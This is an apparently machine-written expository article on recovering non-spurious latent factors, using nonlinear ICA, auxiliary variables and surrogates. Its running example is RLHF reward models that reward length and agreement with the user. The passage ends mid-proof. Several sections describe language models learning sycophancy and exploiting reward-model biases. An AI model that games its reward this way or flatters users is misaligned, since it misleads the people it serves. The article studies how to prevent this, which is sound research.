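# Recovering non-spurious latent factors from observational data, with and without a surrogate for the confounder

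## Latent factors, spurious factors and surrogates

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers often treat their data as generated by unobserved variables, called latent factors. For example, exam marks come from students' abilities, the signal at a microphone comes from several people talking at once, and a piece of writing comes from what its author knew and wanted. Researchers have used factor analysis for decades to try to infer latent factors from data. Causal representation learning, a newer branch of machine learning, has the same aim for images and text, where the factors may also influence one another.

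This difficulty matters when predicting an outcome. Some latent factors affect the outcome, while others are only correlated with it in the available data, and a predictor that relies on the latter makes errors when the correlation no longer holds. Reward models are one example. Developers train a reward model on human choices between responses, so that it can score a language model's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train the language model to earn high scores. If the scores depend on something that was only correlated with good responses in the training data, the language model learns to produce it.

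### Quality, length and agreement

Suppose a user asks a question and gets two responses. Each response has latent factors Z = (Q, L, A), where Q is its quality, L is its length, and A is its agreement with what the user already believes. A mixing function g turns these factors into the text T = g(Z), and both g and Z are unknown. Much of the theory assumes that g is invertible, so that the text determines the values of its factors. T has to include the question as well as the response, because nobody can tell from a response alone whether it agrees with the user. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) makes the same point about factual correctness.

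Length here means padding, or how far a response stretches out its content. It is latent because a word count measures padding only roughly, since some questions need long answers.

An annotator, the person whose judgements supply the training data, reads both responses and picks one. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt x and responses y and y',

P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y')),

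where r is the reward, a number that the annotator implicitly attaches to each response, and sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only differences enter the formula, which limits what choices can reveal about r.

A short, correct response might have Q = 2, L = 1, A = 0, and a long, flattering, weaker one Q = 1, L = 3, A = 1. If r = Q, the scores differ by 1 and the better response wins with probability 0.73. If r = Q + L/2 + A/2, the scores are 2.5 and 3, and the better response wins with probability 0.38. Adding L and A to r reverses the ranking, even though the weight on Q is unchanged.

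Quality is the non-spurious factor because the reward is meant to depend on it. Length and agreement are spurious factors because they are associated with the choices in the data, but the reward is not meant to depend on them. If the developer wants a score for quality, length is spurious even if annotators really like long answers and it therefore influences their choices. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formally define a feature as spurious when the average true reward does not vary with it, with the prompt and all other features held fixed. This definition is relative to a particular distribution of responses and refers to a true reward that nobody records.

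Both factors cause trouble in real systems. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset on 23 features, then predicted the human choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

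Reward models' preferences can differ from the human preferences they are trained to predict. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or sycophancy. Averaged over five features, exaggeration correlated at −0.12 with human preference and at +0.36 with the preferences of a strong reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average rewards of 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses for each prompt. On some prompts, the agreeing responses get the higher average reward, and the share of such prompts is similar across benchmarks and reward-model architectures.

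The direction of a bias can also differ between models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports length bias in all five reward models tested. An older model favoured verbose answers, but several newer ones penalised them, to the point of ranking concise wrong answers above long correct ones. Developers had trained these newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers. A correction that lowers the reward for long answers would make such a model worse, which is one reason to look for a representation that excludes length altogether.

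### Confounders, surrogates and auxiliary variables

Preference data are mostly observational, meaning that researchers record them without setting any variable themselves. An experiment could randomly assign long and short versions of the same answer, but in observational data a response's length depends on what produced it, which can also affect its quality. For example, if a stronger and a weaker language model supply the two responses, and the stronger one writes both better and longer, voters who care only about quality will pick the longer response more often than not.

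Here the identity of the language model is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause (length) and the outcome (the choice) and so creates an association between them. A trait of the person choosing can also be a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. An analyst who does not know which users are experts will overestimate how much ordinary users like jargon. If the researchers had assigned questions at random, expertise would still affect preferences but not which responses a person sees.

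A surrogate is an observed variable that carries information about something unobserved, and its use differs between two literatures. In causal inference, where it is usually called a proxy, the unobserved thing is a confounder. For example, an analyst studying the effect of jargon on choices might use job title as a proxy for medical expertise, in order to compare people with similar expertise. Removing jargon from the representation would not help, because jargon is the cause being studied.

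In representation learning, the unobserved variable is a spurious factor, and the surrogate helps identify what to remove. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, write S for an observed variable that represents the spurious attribute, such as response length or the presence of a certain concept. The latent factors that depend on S form the spurious group Z_S, and the largest set independent of S forms the non-spurious group Z_C. The aim is to recover Z_C, which does not require estimating a causal effect.

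This definition makes the choice of surrogate important. If S is the word count and better answers tend to be longer, then quality depends on S, and the definition classifies it as spurious along with padding. A safer surrogate would affect length but not quality, perhaps a word limit that differs between the two websites the responses come from.

Such a word limit is also an auxiliary variable, which is any observed variable that the distribution of the latent factors varies with. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the examples of a subject's index in a biomedical study and a country's index in an international one. An auxiliary variable may shift every factor at once, whereas a surrogate in the sense of Ng and colleagues must shift the spurious factors and no others.

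### What it means to recover a factor

Before choosing a method to recover latent factors, we need to know whether the data determine them. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observed data. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, we can learn it from unlimited tosses. Suppose instead that a computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the settings (1, 1) and (2, 2) both give heads 84% of the time, and we can't distinguish them with any number of tosses.

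For latent factors the definition needs one more step. Let one model consist of a mixing function g and a distribution for the factors Z, and let a rival model have its own mixing function ĝ and its own distribution. Suppose that both imply exactly the same distribution for T. Given a text, the rival assigns it the factors

Ẑ = ĝ⁻¹(T) = ĝ⁻¹(g(Z)).

The composite ĝ⁻¹∘g translates one model's factors into the other's. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, call it an indeterminacy transformation. Recovery would be perfect if this transformation always left Z unchanged. That requirement is usually too strong, so researchers aim instead for identifiability up to a stated ambiguity. This means that whenever two models agree on the distribution of the observed data, the transformation between their factors belongs to a stated class, and the result is stronger when that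 class is narrower.

Three classes recur in this literature. Splitting quality into correctness Q1 and clarity Q2 helps distinguish the classes in the running example. Then Z = (Q1, Q2, L, A), and the non-spurious group is Z_C = (Q1, Q2).

| Grade | What the theorem promises | A recovery it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Component-wise | Each recovered coordinate is an invertible function of one true factor, in some order | (2L, Q2³, −A, Q1) |
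| Linear | The recovered coordinates are an invertible linear map of all the factors, plus a constant | (Q1 + L, Q1 − L, Q2 + A, Q2 − A) |
| Subspace, for Z_C | The recovered group is an invertible function of Z_C, with nothing from L or A in it | (Q1 + Q2³, Q2) |

Component-wise recovery means Ẑ_j = ψ_j(Z_π(j)), where π reorders the factors and each ψ_j is an invertible function of a single number. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) formally defines a "disentangled" representation this way. Linear recovery means Ẑ = MZ + c for an invertible matrix M. If M only reorders and rescales the factors, recovery is both linear and component-wise. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves recovery of this form under certain assumptions.

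Subspace recovery means Ẑ_C = h(Z_C) with h invertible. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call the same idea block-identifiability and apply it to the content of an image, as distinct from its style. The block-level recovery in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) is stronger because it requires every group of factors to be recovered separately. Ng and colleagues do not recover the spurious group, because their reward model does not use it and recovering it would require stronger assumptions.

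A reward model can represent the intended reward despite the ambiguity that subspace recovery leaves. Suppose the intended reward is Q1 + Q2 and the recovered coordinates are u = Q1 + Q2³ and v = Q2, as in the table. Then u − v³ + v equals Q1 + Q2 exactly. In general, if the intended reward is some function ρ of Z_C, applying ρ∘h⁻¹ to Ẑ_C gives every response the same score. Training on human choices can find this composite function directly, without knowledge of h. It also determines whether a high value of a coordinate is good or bad.

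Xi and Bloem-Reddy state that, for latent-variable models in general, weak identifiability is enough for a task whose result stays the same under all the remaining ambiguities. In practice, the reward model must also be able to fit a nonlinear function. A model that can only take a weighted sum of the coordinates will miss the formula u − v³ + v. Reward models typically use a single linear layer to turn a representation into a score, according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also splits responses into causal factors and non-causal ones such as length and sycophancy. Ng and colleagues use a small neural network instead.

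Linear recovery by itself does not protect against a spurious factor. Half the sum of the four linear coordinates in the table is Q1 + Q2, so a linear model can represent the intended reward. But half the difference between the coordinates Q1 + L and Q1 − L is L, so the model can represent length just as easily, and it will use length if it is fitted to data in which long answers won. Component-wise recovery prevents this, provided that somebody can tell which coordinate is length.

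These grades all describe what unlimited data would determine. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy add that no finite dataset attains it. They also point out that recovering "true" factors presupposes that such factors exist and that the model family includes the process that produced the data. Recovery can fall short of the theory even in simulations, where these assumptions hold by construction. On synthetic data with 20,000 samples for each of two values of the surrogate, Ng and colleagues predicted the true non-spurious factors from the recovered ones and vice versa, with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.83. They attribute the shortfall from 1 to finite samples and to a training objective that an optimiser may not fully solve.

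### Separating the factors and naming them

Whether the factors can be separated is a different question from whether we can tell from the data which of them are spurious. The factors are separated if some part of the recovered representation contains information about quality and none about length or agreement. Ng and colleagues prove one theorem that achieves this with a surrogate and another that instead uses several annotators with differing concerns.

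Recovering the latent factors does not reveal which of them are spurious. Component-wise recovery returns unlabeled coordinates in arbitrary order, so a coordinate that predicts choices well could represent quality or length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, preference data alone do not fully identify which features are causal and which are spurious, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. Collecting more data of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity.

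Agreement with the user is the harder of the two spurious factors in this respect, because the user is sometimes right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far responses in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. For each dataset they calculated a margin, the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred minus the share in which the less agreeable one was. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as valid factual claims, for which the margins in the same three datasets were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five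 countries.

So annotators who reward agreement may be rewarding correctness, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model trained on the annotators' choices could still learn a broader link between agreement and reward. Whether A is spurious then depends on what the user claimed, and the three-factor example doesn't include the user's claim.

Whoever chooses the surrogate S decides what counts as spurious. Without a surrogate, the definition of spurious has to come from an assumption about the annotators or about the structure of the factors.

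## Why observed data alone do not determine the factors, and what an auxiliary variable adds

If the mixing function can be any invertible function, texts alone do not determine the factors behind them. Having more texts or knowing the exact distribution of every factor does not help, because many transformations change the factors' values without changing their distribution. Applying one of these transformations to the factors and undoing it in the mixing function gives a different model that fits the texts equally well.

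### Rotating the factors

Take quality Q and padding L from the running example. Suppose that across responses they are independent and that each has a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(Q, L) = (1/2π) exp(−(Q² + L²)/2).

This depends only on the distance from the origin, r = √(Q² + L²). Turning the whole plane about the origin moves the individual points but leaves their distances, and so the density, unchanged. A turn of 45° gives

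Q̂ = (Q − L)/√2 and L̂ = (Q + L)/√2,

which are again independent standard normal variables. Now let a rival model use Q̂ and L̂ as its factors, with a mixing function that first undoes the turn and then applies g. It generates the same texts as the true model, with the same probabilities. A good response with average padding, Q = 2 and L = 0, has Q̂ = L̂ = 1.41, so under the rival model it is fairly good and fairly padded.

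Factor analysts have long known this problem as factor rotation. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that ordinary variational autoencoders have it too. A variational autoencoder pairs a neural network that generates data from latent variables with one that estimates those variables from data. The latent variables usually have a standard normal distribution, so any rotation of them fits the data equally well.

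If the mixing can be nonlinear, the angle of the turn can also vary with distance from the origin. Suppose that points at distance r turn by 45° × r². The joint distribution of two independent standard normal variables is the same in every direction, so the points at any distance are spread evenly around a ring. Turning a ring by a fixed angle keeps its points evenly spread, so the distribution over the whole plane stays the same. The map is smooth, and turning each ring back undoes it.

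This distorts the recovered factor far more than an ordinary rotation would, yet the rival model still fits the observed data perfectly. At L = 0, responses with quality 0, 1, 2 and 3 get Q̂ = 0, 0.71, −2 and 2.12, so the recovered coordinate rises, falls and rises again as quality improves.

This also happens when the factors aren't normal. Khemakhem and colleagues give a method that works for independent factors with any continuous distributions. They convert each factor to its percentile, convert the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable, rotate, and convert back. For example, let Q and L each be uniform between 0 and 1. A response at (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the normal scale, (0.91, 0.91) after a 45° rotation, and (0.82, 0.82) back on the original scale. The new factors are independent and uniform, like the old ones.

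### Making any two variables independent

A rotation starts from factors that are already independent. In 1952 the statistician Georges Darmois showed how to construct independent variables from dependent ones. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain in their 2023 review, Darmois took two observed variables X1 and X2 and defined a new one from the conditional distribution function:

W = F(X1, X2), where F(a, b) = P(X2 < b | X1 = a).

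Let X1 be a response's word count and X2 its number of technical terms, treating both as continuous. Let W be the fraction of responses of the same length that have fewer technical terms, so a 300-word response with more technical terms than 70% of 300-word responses has W = 0.7. W is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every length, so it is independent of X1. X1 and W together also determine X2, so they account for the data completely, as two true independent factors would.

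The construction gives different factors if we start from the other variable. Suppose the two standardised counts are jointly normal with correlation 0.6. Starting from X1, and putting W on a normal scale, the construction pairs X1 with (X2 − 0.6X1)/0.8. Starting from X2, it pairs X2 with (X1 − 0.6X2)/0.8. Each pair consists of two independent standard normal variables and reproduces the data exactly. We could also transform the variables first, for instance into X1 + X2² and X2, and then start from X1 + X2², which makes it one of the "factors". The factors are independent in every case, so we cannot use independence to choose among these descriptions.

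Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the construction to any number of variables in 1999. As Khemakhem and colleagues restate the theorem, every random vector can be transformed into independent standard normal variables. The vector must have a continuous distribution. The proof transforms the variables one at a time, making each independent of those before it, much as the Gram-Schmidt procedure makes vectors perpendicular. The first variable changes only by a monotonic rescaling.

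Combining this theorem with a rotation R gives the general impossibility result. The transformed factors

Ẑ = H⁻¹(R H(Z))

have exactly the same distribution as Z. This is true even if the factors depend on one another, so an analyst who knew the full joint distribution of quality, length and agreement still could not work out their values from the texts.

### Describing every remaining ambiguity

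An invertible map is measure-preserving if it leaves a distribution unchanged, even if it moves individual points. Rotations preserve the standard normal distribution, and so do maps that rotate each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. Stretching does not, because it changes the variance.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy use such maps, and maps that carry one distribution to another, to characterise every ambiguity that a model leaves. They prove that a transformation of the factors is a remaining ambiguity exactly when it meets two conditions:

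- It equals ĝ⁻¹∘g for two mixing functions that the model allows.
- It carries one distribution of the factors that the model allows to another, or to itself.

In classical factor analysis, the mixing is linear and the factors have a standard normal distribution. The transformation must then be a linear map that preserves this distribution, so it can only be a rotation or a reflection. The rotation whose angle varies with distance from the origin also preserves the distribution, but it isn't linear, so linear mixing rules it out.

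If the model allows every invertible mixing function, every invertible transformation meets the condition on mixing, so only the condition on distributions can rule any of them out. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that measure-preserving maps other than the identity almost always exist. An analyst therefore has to restrict the mixing functions, the distributions of the factors, or both. Restricting the mixing functions or the structure of the factors can make an auxiliary variable unnecessary.

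### Why linear mixtures are an exception

Independent component analysis (ICA) restricts both the factors and how they are mixed. In its linear form, the observed vector is X = MZ, where M is an unknown invertible matrix and the factors Z are independent and non-Gaussian. This is the usual model for separating several voices recorded by several microphones. Comon proved in 1994 that only the order, scale and signs of the factors then remain undetermined.

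Mixing independent variables makes them look more Gaussian, in line with the central limit theorem. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a normal variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. If Q and L are independent and uniform with equal variances, (Q + L)/√2 has an excess kurtosis of −0.6, halfway to the normal value. An analyst can therefore search for the linear combinations of the observed variables that are least Gaussian.

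Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof, which is especially simple for two factors. The analyst first rescales the data so that the observed variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation by some angle θ undetermined (apart from reflections). Suppose that the rotated variables X1 and X2 are also independent. Their joint log density is then a sum of a function of X1 and a function of X2, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Writing ℓ1 and ℓ2 for the log densities of the true factors, this derivative works out as

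sin θ cos θ (ℓ1″(Z1) − ℓ2″(Z2)) = 0, for all Z1 and Z2.

Either θ is a multiple of 90°, which only swaps the factors or flips their signs, or ℓ1″ and ℓ2″ are equal everywhere, which requires both to be the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so in the second case both factors are Gaussian. If the factors are non-Gaussian, only rotations by multiples of 90° give independent variables.

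This argument fails for nonlinear mixing because non-Gaussianity no longer distinguishes the true factors from wrong ones. After Darmois's construction, we can transform each variable separately to have any continuous distribution, and the two variables stay independent. If the true factors are uniform, we can make the wrong ones uniform too, so the wrong factors are no more Gaussian than the true ones.

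### Comparing two websites

Analysts can also separate linear mixtures of normal factors if the factors' variances differ between parts of the data. Suppose that responses come from two websites and that Q and L are independent normal variables with mean 0 on each. Both have variance 1 on the first website. On the second, quality varies more, so the variances are (4, 1). We observe only the mixtures

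X1 = (Q − L)/√2 and X2 = (Q + L)/√2.

On the first website, X1 and X2 are uncorrelated with variance 1, so every rotation of them fits equally well. On the second website, each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. The factor Q = (X1 + X2)/√2 has variance 4 there, while L = (X2 − X1)/√2 still has variance 1. Any other pair of perpendicular directions gives correlated variables on the second website. The two covariance matrices together determine the axes, although each factor's sign remains unknown.

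If the variances on the second website are (4, 4) instead, its covariance matrix is four times that of the first. Every direction has variance 4, so every rotation still fits the data. The factors' distributions have changed a great deal, but both changed in the same way, so the change doesn't distinguish one factor from the other.

The calculation extends to any linear mixture X = MZ. If C1 and C2 are the covariance matrices on the two websites, then C2C1⁻¹ = M diag(4, 1) M⁻¹, where diag(4, 1) is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of M, up to scale. With variances (4, 4), the product is four times the identity matrix, so every nonzero vector is an eigenvector.

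For nonlinear mixing, we can compare densities instead of covariances. Let p1(x) and p2(x) be the densities of an observed response x on the two websites. To get from the density of the factors to the density of x, we multiply by a Jacobian term, which measures how much the mixing function stretches or compresses space near x. Both websites share the same mixing function, so this term cancels when we subtract the logarithms. With variances (1, 1) and (4, 1),

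log p2(x) − log p1(x) = (3/8)Q² − log 2.

The left side depends only on observed data, and the right side depends on quality but not on padding, however complicated the mixing function is. A third website with variances (1, 4) would give L² in the same way. If the two websites instead had variances (1, 1) and (4, 4), the difference would be (3/8)(Q² + L²) − 2 log 2, which gives only the distance from the origin. Rotating each ring of points by its own angle leaves this distance unchanged, so the comparison cannot rule out such a rotation.

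### From time segments to any auxiliary variable

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) turns this comparison into a training method. The method divides a time series into segments and trains a neural network to identify which segment each data point comes from. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best classifier computes the differences in log density between segments. The network's last hidden layer must therefore contain the information that determines those differences.

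In their basic model, the log density of factor i in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)t(Zᵢ), plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The function t is fixed, while the number λᵢ(τ) changes between segments. In the website example, t(z) = z² and λ = −1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance. For n factors, the table of changes λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) must have rank n, which requires at least n + 1 segments. The hidden layer then equals t(Z₁), ..., t(Zₙ) up to an invertible linear map. Linear ICA can undo that map because the t(Zᵢ) are non-Gaussian and the model treats the factors as independent.

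The segment number matters only because the factors' distributions change with it. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replace it with any observed auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the previous data point. They assume that the factors are independent given u:

log p(z | u) = q1(z1, u) + ... + qn(zn, u).

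Their classifier learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. They prove that the factors can be recovered component-wise if u affects them in a sufficiently varied way. Specifically, at each point z, the first and second derivatives of every qᵢ with respect to its factor form a vector of 2n numbers for each value of u. At every z, there must be 2n + 1 values of u such that subtracting the vector for one of them from each of the others gives 2n linearly independent vectors.

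The one-function model of Hyvärinen and Morioka cannot satisfy this condition. Changing λᵢ scales the first and second derivatives for factor i by the same amount, so the differences span at most n of the 2n dimensions. For such models, the 2019 paper proves recovery only up to a linear map of the functions t(Zᵢ), as Hyvärinen and Morioka had.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem and colleagues put these ideas into a variational autoencoder. Their model has observed data X = f(Z) + ε, where f is an invertible mixing function onto its range and ε is noise that is independent of the factors. Given u, the factors are independent, with density

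p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ bᵢ(zᵢ) exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)) / Cᵢ(u),

where j runs from 1 to k. The functions bᵢ and tᵢⱼ are the same for every u, the parameters λᵢⱼ(u) vary with it, and Cᵢ(u) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A normal factor whose variance alone changes has k = 1, with t = z². If its mean changes too, k = 2, with functions z and z².

The main condition is that the parameters λ(u) vary enough with u. There must be nk + 1 values of u, written u0, u1, ..., for which the matrix D with columns λ(u1) − λ(u0), λ(u2) − λ(u0) and so on is invertible. Two factors with k = 1 need three values. Three websites with variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) give the columns (3/8, 0) and (0, 3/8), so D is invertible. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) give (3/8, 3/8) and (4/9, 4/9), so D is not invertible, and adding more websites whose two variances are equal would not change this.

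The proof has three steps. Suppose that two models imply the same distribution of X for every u.

1. Remove the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of a distribution by a factor that depends only on the noise. If this factor is non-zero almost everywhere, we can divide it out, so the two models also agree on the noise-free data.
2. Compare values of u. Take the log density at each value and subtract the log density at u0. The Jacobian terms and the functions bᵢ cancel. With t(z) for the list of all tᵢⱼ(zᵢ), and hats marking the rival model, this leaves Dᵀt(z) = D̂ᵀt̂(ẑ) + constants. Since D is invertible, t(z) = Bt̂(ẑ) + c for some matrix B and vector c.
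3. Show that B is invertible. This follows if the functions tᵢⱼ are differentiable and none of them is redundant.

At this point the models can still differ by a linear map between t(z) and t̂(ẑ). In the variance example, the rival model's quality coordinate satisfies Q̂² = aQ² + bL² + c for some numbers a, b and c. Q̂ is zero along a curve in the (Q, L) plane, so Q̂² reaches its minimum everywhere on that curve. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum at only one point, and if either were negative, it would have no minimum. So one of them is zero, and Q̂ depends only on quality or only on padding.

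Khemakhem and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for k = 1, provided that the functions t are not monotonic and the mixing function has continuous partial derivatives. A separate proof covers k ≥ 2 under similar smoothness conditions. Both proofs establish component-wise recovery.

An important exception arises when the factors are normal and u changes only their means. The difference in log density is then linear in Q and L, and a rival model can rotate the factors and their means together without changing the data. The factors are therefore recovered only up to a linear transformation, so padding can still enter a reward model. Suppose a website's word limit shifts average padding and nothing else. A rival model can describe this as a shift in a mixture of its two factors, because the theorem does not assume that the limit affects padding alone, and a surrogate supplies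 this kind of information.

The table compares the three conditions for four factors, such as correctness, clarity, length and agreement.

| Theorem | Values of u needed | With four factors | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and Morioka | n + 1 | 5 | Functions t(Zᵢ), up to a linear map that linear ICA can undo |
| Hyvärinen and colleagues, general theorem of 2019 | 2n + 1 | 9 | Component-wise |
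| Khemakhem and colleagues | nk + 1 | 5 if k = 1, 9 if k = 2 | Component-wise, except in cases such as normal factors with only their means changing |

These counts are enough for the proofs, but special cases can require fewer, as the linear example with two websites showed. Theorems that recover the non-spurious factors only as a block also require less.

Khemakhem and colleagues argue that D is almost surely invertible if the parameters vary randomly and independently across enough values of u. With limited data, though, D can be so close to non-invertible that small errors in the estimated densities become large errors in the factors. This happens if quality and padding vary almost in step across websites.

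The training method also matters. In one simulation by Khemakhem and colleagues, a single observed variable was enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but failed to recover the factors, because classification did not require learning the densities precisely. The identifiable variational autoencoder, which fits the full data distribution, did not have this problem.

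When u is added, Xi and Bloem-Reddy's two conditions require a rival transformation to work for every value of u at once, so each new value can shrink the set of ambiguities but never enlarge it. They also show that no ambiguity remains if the analyst fixes the factors' distributions in advance for enough suitably different values of u. Everyone who fits the model then gets the same representation, but how to choose those distributions is an open question. A wrong choice would give a unique representation that might not match the true factors.

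### Applying the conditions to texts

Factors that are independent given u can still be correlated overall, and the theorems cover this case. For example, if one website's responses are both better and longer than another's, Q and L are correlated in the pooled data even if they are independent within each website.

In their 2019 paper, Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against using an auxiliary variable u that is a deterministic function of the observed data, because the factors may then not be conditionally independent given u. The word count of a response is such a function. Suppose the count is the sum of useful content and padding. Among responses of exactly 300 words, those with more content must have less padding, so the two are dependent given u even if they are independent overall. A word limit that each website set before anyone wrote the responses avoids this problem.

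Text creates another difficulty because it is discrete. Continuous factors have more possible values than there are finite texts, so no mixing function can give every combination of factors its own text. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their theorem extended to discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery is still possible with discrete data, but the theorem does not prove it. Analysts applying these results to language therefore have to treat a numerical representation of the text as if it were continuous.

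### Factors that depend on one another

If better answers need more words even within one website, Q and L are dependent given u. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 on both websites, with variances (1, 1) on the first and (4, 1) on the second. An analyst who assumes independence looks for two combinations that are uncorrelated on both websites, and finds Q − 0.35L and L − 0.18Q. These fit both covariance matrices perfectly, but the coordinate for quality includes padding. The mistake would show up on a third website with the same correlation and variances (1, 4), where the two combinations have a covariance of about −0.53.

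One solution is to let the factors depend on each other in any way that u does not change. When we subtract log densities for different values of u, the terms that do not vary with u cancel, including any term that links Q with L. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that the basic theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues, which gives recovery up to a linear map of the functions t, therefore doesn't need independent factors. In their 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a general framework of this kind, called independently modulated component analysis.

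A constant correlation is not enough to meet this condition. In the example above, the correlation is 0.5 on both websites, yet for normal factors the difference in log density contains the term −QL/3. This is because changing the variance of quality changes the coefficient of QL in the log density, even when the correlation stays fixed.

Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026) solve the case with constant correlations for linear mixtures in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*. Their data come from several domains, such as hospitals or experimental subjects. The factors can depend on each other in any way, and their joint distribution is the same in every domain, but each domain multiplies each factor by its own scaling before a shared matrix mixes them. If the scalings vary enough, the covariance matrices determine the mixing matrix up to the order and scale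 of its columns. Inverting the mixing then gives the individual factors, although their signs can differ between domains unless all the scalings within each domain have the same sign.

Their condition for n factors uses

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/24

domains, which is 5 for two factors, 35 for four and 715 for ten. This is the number of different products of four scalings, with repeats allowed, and it comes from the proof. The squared correlation between two factors in a rival model must be the same in every domain. Written in terms of the true factors, this requirement becomes an equation in products of four scalings. With enough sufficiently different domains, every coefficient in the equation must be zero, and this is possible only if the rival model merely reorders and rescales the true factors.

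Xu and colleagues describe this number as sufficient but not necessary, and their simulations support this. With ten dependent factors and only ten domains, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.998 with the true ones. On the same data, standard linear ICA reached 0.78, and the identifiable variational autoencoder, which assumes the factors are independent given the domain, reached 0.77.

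The method became less accurate as the mixing became more nonlinear, so it does not solve the problem for texts. It also requires the scale of the factors to vary across domains while the correlations between them stay the same. A website with a word limit would break this condition, because the limit shortens long answers but not short ones.

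## Isolating the non-spurious factors when a surrogate is observed

A reward model needs only the non-spurious factors, and these don't have to be separated from one another. Ng and colleagues state a theorem that the non-spurious factors can be recovered as a group when the surrogate takes as few as two values. However, the theorem's main assumption cannot hold for continuous factors when the surrogate takes finitely many values, and its conclusion can then be false.

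### The surrogate theorem

In the model, T = g(Z), with g invertible. Each latent factor is a function of noise and the factors that directly influence it, and these influences form no cycles. As before, Z_C is the largest set of factors independent of the surrogate S, and Z_S contains the rest.

The theorem allows non-spurious factors to influence spurious ones. For example, quality influences length if better answers need more words. Influence in the other direction would normally carry the effect of S into Z_C, which would contradict the definition of Z_C. Ng and colleagues therefore order the factors in their training method so that no spurious factor influences a non-spurious one.

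The main assumption, A1, concerns sets of factor values. Write 𝒵_S for all possible values of Z_S. Let A be any set of values of Z that has nonzero measure and is not of the form B × 𝒵_S, where B is a set of values of Z_C. Then there must be two surrogate values s₁ and s₂ such that

P(Z ∈ A | S = s₁) ≠ P(Z ∈ A | S = s₂).

A set of the form B × 𝒵_S restricts only the non-spurious factors, as in "quality is between 1 and 2". A1 therefore requires the probability of every event involving the spurious factors to change with S.

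Under A1, any model of the same form that fits the joint distribution of T and S recovers Ẑ_C = h(Z_C) for some invertible h. In other words, Z_C is subspace identifiable.

### How the proof works

Suppose responses come from two websites, one with a tight word limit (S = −1) and one with a loose limit (S = +1). Quality Q is standard normal on both. Padding L is independent of quality and normal with variance 1, with mean −1 on the first website and +1 on the second.

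Suppose a rival model uses Q + L as its quality coordinate. The true values of (Q, L) for which this coordinate is between 1 and 2 form a diagonal band in the plane, called the pre-image of the interval. Since Q + L has mean S and variance 2, the band has probability 0.06 on the first website and 0.26 on the second. The distribution of the rival's coordinate therefore depends on S, which violates the model's requirement for Ẑ_C.

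The general proof has the same structure. Let ψ = ĝ⁻¹∘g map the true factors to the rival's, and let ψ_C be the part of ψ that outputs Ẑ_C.

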